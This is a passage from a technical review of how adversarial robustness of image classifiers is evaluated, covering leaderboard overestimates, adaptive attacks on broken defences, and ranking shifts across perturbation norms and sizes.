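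The defence had attracted some cautious enthusiasm because its AutoAttack score was high but believable, and perturbations aimed at "cat" looked like cats, as they had in earlier robust networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original evaluation could have worked. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Then they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

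Their own attack used known techniques, which they added one at a time.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| + search on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| + average each gradient over many random draws | 27.5% |
| + more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% |

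The attacker searches for a perturbation on a simplified copy of the defence, in which CrossMax is replaced, and then tries it on the real defence, where it often still works. This replacement caused the largest single drop in the score. On CIFAR-100, the score fell from 47.9% to 13.6%.

These figures come from 100 test images, which gives a standard error of about 3 points at this level, much smaller than the 51-point drop. They also apply only to the version without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported higher scores for larger models and for a combination with adversarial training, but had not released those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them.

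### A front end that changes almost nothing: about 70 points

The largest error comes from a model that was not intended as a defence. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a tiny learning rate. There was no obvious reason for an attack to fail, because the front end barely altered the images and its skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output, normally helps gradients to flow.

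Yet on CIFAR-10, a conventionally trained ResNet-18 with this front end kept 88% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. Its accuracy was 75% under the gradient attacks in AutoAttack and 1% under the Square attack.

To defeat Square as well, Boytsov and colleagues combined three such networks and picked one at random for every query. An improvement in the loss is then no longer a reliable sign that Square's last change helped, because it may have come from a different network. The front end is still needed to stop gradient attacks. Three plain ResNet-18s in the same arrangement kept 76% accuracy under Square but only 2% under ordinary PGD.

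Boytsov and colleagues tested the ensembles with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, to which they added the Square attack. The best ensembles scored 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet, when the top leaderboard scores were 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. The ensembles' scores come from samples of 200 to 500 images, so they matched the leaders but may not have beaten them. The ensembles lost almost no accuracy on unattacked images.

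Because the front end changes so little, the tailored attack can ignore it when computing gradients and then apply the resulting perturbation to the complete model. This reduced the three ensembles' accuracies to 5%, 3% and 0%.

Boytsov and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front end. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 on 500 images. For the tailored attack here, they ran APGD on the classifier alone and transferred the results.

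| ε used in training | One model: gradient attacks | One model: with Square added | One model: tailored attack | Random ensemble: AutoAttack | Random ensemble: tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The accuracy of these ensembles does not fall to zero, presumably because the classifiers behind the front end are somewhat robust themselves. But adversarial training made the masking worse. The ensemble trained with the smallest ε has the highest AutoAttack score, 17 points above the best score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the lowest accuracy under the tailored attack.

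### What the leaderboard would let in

RobustBench lists mixed classifiers and MeanSparse, so their errors of one to three points have affected its published scores. Its rule against random elements excludes the two largest failures, "Ensemble everything everywhere" and Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles.

The entry rules would not exclude every defence in between, since a network with dummy classes meets all three. But the 58.61% came from its developers' own test, and RobustBench's maintainers would probably have had to merge the network's paired outputs to fit a ten-class benchmark.

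A single adversarially trained model with Boytsov and colleagues' front end would also qualify. For the version trained at ε = 8/255, Square lowers the score to about 22 points below what the gradient attacks reach, more than a hundred times the margin that triggers AutoAttack's warning. A careful reader would see that something was wrong, but the listed score would still be 60.8%, at least 17 points too high, until somebody submitted a better attack.

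### Standard attacks and adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues made the best-known case for adaptive attacks in 2020, when AutoAttack was new. As Boytsov and colleagues point out, Tramèr's group noted in passing that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several models whose accuracy was close to zero under attacks designed for them. A fixed attack makes assumptions about a model, such as that its outputs correspond to the classes or that its gradients help find adversarial examples. A new defence can accidentally break one of these assumptions and get a high score, which its developers will have little reason to doubt.

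Zhang and colleagues think the remaining problem is mostly one of method. In their view, breaking a defence no longer requires new ideas, only the patience to try known techniques until one works or none are left. They want developers to attack their own defences this way before publishing, but developers gain nothing when their own attack succeeds. Amini and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for MeanSparse, but it was weaker than the standard APGD they had already run.

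The argument for a standard attack is that it makes results comparable. If experts spend a month attacking one model and an afternoon attacking another, the difference between the scores partly reflects how much effort the attackers made. RobustBench's ranking by best known accuracy already has a mild form of this problem. Applying one fixed attack to every model avoids it, and the resulting scores have held up well for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

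Custom attacks can also be wrong. The one in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report ran in stages, and each stage measured its perturbation from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the allowed limit. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the original defence.

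That safeguard addresses much of the objection about reliability. Anyone can verify a successful attack by measuring the saved perturbations and running the model on them, however the attacker found them. A failed adaptive attack can't be verified this way, and the failure may be due as much to the attacker as to the model. RobustBench's practice of using AutoAttack for the first score and accepting any verified lower one therefore makes sense. But a high AutoAttack score for a model that departs from plain adversarial training should count for little until someone independent has tried to break it.

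AI agents may ease the shortage of people willing to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether agents can write attacks on image defences without human help, and scores them by the share of adversarial examples they find against each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* described the task as hard but not intractable for the language models of early 2025, and AI models have since become much better at long programming tasks. Much of the work of breaking "Ensemble everything everywhere" was programming of this kind, such as replacing one operation, averaging the gradients, changing the loss and trying again. If one agent attacked every leaderboard entry with the same budget, the attacks would be adaptive and the effort roughly equal, though the results would need the same independent check on the size of the perturbations.

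## How ranks change with perturbation size and norm

Every leaderboard score holds for one norm and one perturbation size. Changing either can reorder the models even if the attack finds every adversarial example, because the evaluator is then measuring robustness to a different set of perturbations. Such a reordering does not correct an overestimate, although it looks similar.

### Four measures of size

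Take an image with only four pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and two ways of altering it.

| Norm | What it measures | Change by (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | Change by (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.02 |

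The concentrated change is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the spread-out change is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. (Strictly speaking, ℓ0 isn't a norm, but the field calls it one.)

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, set out how the measures are related for an image with *d* values:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

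If the limit ε is the same number under every norm, ℓ∞ allows every change that ℓ1 and ℓ2 allow and more, so a model that is robust under ℓ∞ is also robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2. This guarantee helps little in practice, because evaluators use much larger limits for the other norms. On CIFAR-10 the usual limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes of 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 limit.

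At these limits, ℓ∞ allows some changes that ℓ2 does not, and vice versa. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is allowed under ℓ∞, but the change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 is allowed under ℓ2 but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

A pair of linear classifiers shows how this can reverse a ranking. For a classifier with the score *w*·*x* + *b*, which predicts one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative, the distance from an image to the boundary is

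$$d_\infty = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 1, and the prediction changes when the score falls below 0. The first has weights (1, 0) and the second has weights (0.6, 0.6). Under ℓ∞, the image is 1 from the decision boundary of the first classifier and 0.83 from that of the second, so the first is more robust. Under ℓ2, the distances are 1 and 1.18, so the second is more robust. The order changes because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every input value a little, which is most effective when the weights are spread over many values.

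### From one score to a robustness curve

A minimum-norm attack, such as AutoAttack's FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If it finds a change of size *d*(*x*) for each image *x*, one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack have a distance of zero. Like a single score, the measured curve is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

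The curves of two models can cross. The table gives invented distances for five images, in units of 1/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Model Q | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 8.6 |

At ε = 3/255, Q leads 100% to 80%. At 8/255, P leads 60% to 40%. At 11/255, Q leads again, 40% to 0%. P does well at 8/255 because three of its distances are just above 8/255.

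Real training can produce this pattern. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that the curves of two networks for handwritten digits and clothing bent near the ε used in training. They suspected that training had pushed the decision boundaries just past that distance. They also proved that, for any two separate sets of perturbation sizes, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one is more robust at every size in the first set and the other at every size in the second.

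Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows the same problem on real images, though with small networks of two convolutional layers. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under PGD, with each method's rank in brackets.

| ε | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 (1) | 57 (3) | 58 (2) | 46 (4) |
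| 4/255 | 32 (3) | 43 (1) | 37 (2) | 26 (4) |
| 8/255 | 8 (4) | 27 (1) | 16 (2) | 9 (3) |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at the smallest perturbation size and the worst at the largest. Results for a single size cannot show this change in rank. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one size.

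### Choosing attacks within a query budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues measured whole curves for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each model and norm, so each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points. All the ImageNet models and 12 of the CIFAR-10 models were trained for ℓ∞. The other eight were trained for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or a mixture of norms.

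They started from seven minimum-norm attacks, each with variants that restart from random points or target one of nine wrong classes. One of the seven is a version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation limit after each success and widens it after each failure.

ℓ0 needs a special attack, since a count of changed values gives no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth sum:

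$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, so it counts as almost one changed value, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack also resets the smallest changes to zero while it runs. Against the 2019 CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabelled data, it had to change only 11 of the 3,072 values in the median image.

Running all the attacks and variants in full would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues chose a subset greedily. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model. The procedure begins with no attacks and considers every way of giving one attack more queries. It picks the option with the largest gain per query,

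$$\frac{\text{new optimality} - \text{old optimality}}{\text{queries added}}$$

and repeats until the budget runs out or nothing helps. Optimality is AttackBench's measure, here of how close the chosen attacks come to the full pool. If 300 more queries for one attack would raise optimality by 0.6 points, and 1,000 for another would raise it by 1.0, the first option wins, with 0.2 points per hundred queries against 0.1.

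The attacks were chosen using 17 of the models, and the other 13 were held out for testing. Each norm has three sets of attacks, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the one before it.

### Results against AutoAttack

The table compares the largest set with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with.

| Norm | Usual size, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Models on which the set is at least as strong at that size | Average difference at that size | Models on which it is at least as strong over the whole curve |
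|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 and 40 | 10 | 0.6 points stronger | 13 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 and 3.0 | 13 | 1.5 points stronger | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 and 4/255 | 5 | 0.2 points weaker | 10 |

Under ℓ∞, the norm that matters most for the leaderboard, the new attacks do not improve on AutoAttack at the usual perturbation size, even though AutoAttack needed at most 6,691 queries per image on these models. Scionis and colleagues point out that they optimised for the whole curve, not for one size. The mix of attacks may also contribute, because the greedy choice gave no queries to APGD with the targeted DLR loss, the strongest part of AutoAttack on ordinary models.

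The ℓ2 result on three ImageNet models trained for ℓ∞ seems more worrying for AutoAttack. The model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues falls from 20.3% to 15.5%, and the other two fall by about 4 points. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, however, the new attacks give the same scores as AutoAttack or scores up to 0.1 points higher. Those four models were among the 17 used to choose the new attacks, which should have favoured the new attacks if anything.

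AutoAttack's ℓ2 errors therefore occur mostly on models that were not trained to resist ℓ2 changes. RobustBench tests models under the threat models used in their training, so the 1.5-point average is weak evidence about the scores on its ℓ2 board.

The comparison over whole curves is also less direct than the one at a single size. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and joined the points with straight lines. Their own attacks all rely on gradients, and they acknowledge that the method can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack can still use Square against these defences, because Square doesn't need gradients.

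### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues compare each curve with a "defence frontier". This is the curve of an imaginary model that takes, for each image, the largest distance achieved by any model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index is

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under the curve of model } f}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}$$

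The area under a model's curve is its average distance, because an image with distance *d* counts as robust for every ε from 0 up to *d* and so contributes *d* to the total. In the five-image example, the larger distances are 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14, which average 9.0. P's index is 7.0/9.0, or 78%, and Q's is 8.6/9.0, or 96%. Q ranks first, although P is ahead at 8/255.

The index therefore ranks models by their average smallest successful perturbation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, had already listed that average as a common definition of robustness. Adding a new model to the pool can change every model's index but not the order of the existing models, because they all share the same denominator.

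The index removes the need to choose one ε, but giving equal weight to every perturbation size up to the point where the frontier reaches zero is also a choice. Some of those perturbations may be large enough to change what the picture shows, and a model still gets credit for resisting them.

### How far the models move

Scionis and colleagues call rankings under AutoAttack highly unstable. Across the perturbation sizes they tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models move by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models move by at least two under ℓ∞.

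Some of these changes in rank are unavoidable, because models near ε = 0 are ranked by ordinary accuracy, and at very large perturbation sizes most models' accuracies approach zero and differ by a few images. A fairer test of the leaderboard is to compare the order at the usual size with the order on the index. The next table does this using published scores, leaving out pairs that tie under AutoAttack.

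| Dataset and norm | Pairs of models | Pairs in the opposite order on the index |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 189 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 190 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 185 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 45 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 45 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 45 | 4 |

CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 is the only case where the rankings disagree much, and 20 of its 31 reversed pairs involve one of two models trained wholly or partly against ℓ1 perturbations. One of them, by Jiang and colleagues, ranks 14th at the usual ℓ2 perturbation size and third on the index. The other, by Maini and colleagues, scores 12.2 points below a model by Wang and colleagues at the usual size but scores above it at larger sizes.

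Under ℓ∞, all three reversals on CIFAR-10 are near the top of the ranking. A 2021 model by Gowal and colleagues scores 66.5% at 8/255, behind the models by Cui and Wang, which tie at 67.8%. On the index it rises from third to first, scoring 87.7 to their 83.8 and 83.7. Its average smallest perturbation is about 5% larger than theirs, so it must be more accurate than they are at some other perturbation sizes. The third reversal is between the fourth- and fifth-place models.

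On ImageNet, the model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ranks first at 4/255 with 53.9%, but fourth on the index, behind three models by Singh and colleagues.

| ImageNet model | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Place | Index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0 | 4 |
| Singh, first model | 53.8% | 2 | 83.9 | 1 |
| Singh, second model | 53.0% | 3 | 82.0 | 2 |
| Singh, third model | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5 | 3 |
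| Debenedetti | 46.0% | 5 | 65.9 | 6 |
| Chen | 45.2% | 6 | 74.1 | 5 |

The lead at 4/255 is a single image out of 1,000, so the top two are tied at that size. The difference on the index is much larger, with an average distance 12% greater for Singh's first model. Even Chen's model, 8.7 points behind Rodríguez-Muñoz's at 4/255, is ahead of it at larger sizes. A buyer choosing between the top two models would learn more from their curves than from their leaderboard scores. (A figure caption in *Adversarial Frontiers* calls the crossing with Chen's model the only one observed beyond the usual ℓ∞ size. Other ℓ∞ curves must cross somewhere, though, or the index could not reverse their order.)

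The order on the index hardly changes as the attack budget rises from 4,000 to 12,000 queries. It is identical at all three budgets for six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. The exceptions, both on CIFAR-10, are a tie under ℓ1 and some small swaps under ℓ0. This suggests that the choice of budget matters little, though the larger budgets mostly add more runs of similar attacks.

### Training for one norm and testing under another

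Changing the norm moves models much further than changing the size does. The table gives places among the 20 CIFAR-10 models on the index.

| Model | Trained for | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade 2021, first ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade 2021, second ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang 2023 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Maini 2020 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
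| Zhong 2024 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The cleanest comparison is between Rade's two models, which share an architecture and come from the same paper. At the usual perturbation sizes, the model trained for ℓ∞ scores 57.4% under ℓ∞ and 65.3% under ℓ2, while the one trained for ℓ2 scores 44.0% and 77.1%, so neither is more robust overall.

Training on several norms at once doesn't guarantee a high rank under all of them, as Maini's model shows. Ranks seem to change less between norms on ImageNet, where Singh's three models are in the top four under every norm, but all ten ImageNet models were trained for ℓ∞.

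Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard under several norms. On average, the score under the worst norm was 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ score, and the average score over the norms was 12.3 points below it. The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, but the gap calculated from the results section is 11.2 points. All four models whose profiles Talluri plotted scored lowest under ℓ1.

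The 23.5-point gap depends on how large an ℓ1 change the evaluator allows and how strong the ℓ1 attack is. Talluri used a single ℓ1 attack and allowed changes of up to 10. *Adversarial Frontiers* used stronger attacks and allowed changes of up to 12. Its eleven ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models with scores above zero lose between 36 and 59 points when ℓ1 replaces ℓ∞. Gowal's 2021 model, for example, falls from 66.7% to 7.8%.

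### Ranking by the average or by the worst attack

Attackers need not keep to ℓp norms. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. Besides making ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, the attacks shift colours, move pixels, stretch the image, alter its compressed JPEG form or stay within a limit on perceptual distance, measured by another neural network.

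Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would be misleading. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that very attack. This gives two competitiveness ratios for model *f*:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \operatorname*{average}_{\text{attacks } A} \frac{\text{acc}(f,A)}{\text{acc}^*(A)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{\text{attacks } A} \frac{\text{acc}(f,A)}{\text{acc}^*(A)}$$

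Here acc\* is the accuracy of the specially trained network. If that network reaches 50% accuracy under an attack and a model reaches 40%, the model scores 80 for that attack.

| Place | Best on average | Ratio | Best in the worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with extra data | 67.76 | Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 3.30 |
| 2 | Trained on ℓ2, with synthetic images | 65.44 | Perceptual training | 3.04 |
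| 3 | Trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 63.54 | Regularised, without adversarial examples | 2.47 |

No model is in the top three on both the worst-case and average-case lists. The top three in the worst case rank fourth to sixth in the average case, and they have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images of all 16 models. The second-best model in the average case comes from the same paper as an ℓ∞-trained model that ranks seventh on that list.

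Dai and colleagues correctly conclude that every model does worse than random guessing against its worst attack, but their 180 attacks include very strong ones. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to about 0.1, three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 attacks go up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. Because all the ratios are 3.30 or below, the worst-case ranking may also depend on very few images.

An average over different threat models describes no real attacker, a weakness already noted for DEEPSEC. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform* (2019) calls such a mean "completely uninformative". Dividing by the specialist's accuracy makes the attacks more comparable but doesn't answer this objection. An average can still be useful to someone who expects varied disturbances and no deliberate attacker.

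### Is 8/255 the right size?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of images and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, a random forest given only the images detected every AutoAttack example but missed 53% of those from DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, and 43% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. AutoAttack's examples remained easy to detect at smaller perturbation sizes and became easier to detect at higher image resolutions. The researchers therefore doubt that CIFAR-10 results carry over to practical applications.

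Their experiment is weak evidence against the leaderboard. The classifier had no adversarial training, so tiny changes could fool it, and minimum-norm attacks stop once they have found such a change. They would presumably need larger, more visible changes to fool a robust classifier. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

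Human judges could not recognize the original class of some attacked images, which is a better reason to question the perturbation size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the CIFAR-10 leader, showed people the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. It counted an image as valid if two of four people named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. Leaving them out would raise the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273).

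About 7% of the test set therefore seems to measure something other than model error, contrary to the threat model's assumption. This affects the leaderboard's highest achievable score more clearly than its ranking, because the invalid images came from an attack on one model and the study does not show whether attacks on other models would produce a similar number.

### Whether a lower score elsewhere is an overestimate

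Göpfert and colleagues described both ε and the norm as somewhat arbitrary choices, and *Adversarial Frontiers* argues the same using much larger models. On this view, a table sorted by one number leaves out most of what a user needs to know.

The opposing view is that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the threat model for which robustness was claimed. Carlini and colleagues use the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. They say that finding adversarial examples with ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.1 is useful research but doesn't break the defence, because the claim didn't cover them. Athalye and colleagues likewise ask researchers who test a defence under a different threat model to say explicitly that they are not refuting the original claims. Croce and colleagues fault DEEPSEC for testing models outside the threat model used in training and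 at excessively large perturbation sizes. They also call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient.

The second view is right that the ℓ∞ score of Gowal's model, about 66%, isn't overestimated just because the model keeps 7.8% accuracy under ℓ1. Only a successful ℓ∞ attack within 8/255 could lower that score. But the first view is right that people read the leaderboard as a ranking of robustness in general, and the ranking clearly doesn't hold across norms.

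Perturbation size matters more in practice than norm, because the models on a board were trained for the same kind of perturbation and nobody has a strong argument for 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. RobustBench could publish scores at several sizes on each board without changing its threat models. Judging by the index, most of the ℓ∞ ranking would stay the same, and readers would see which leads depend on the exact size.
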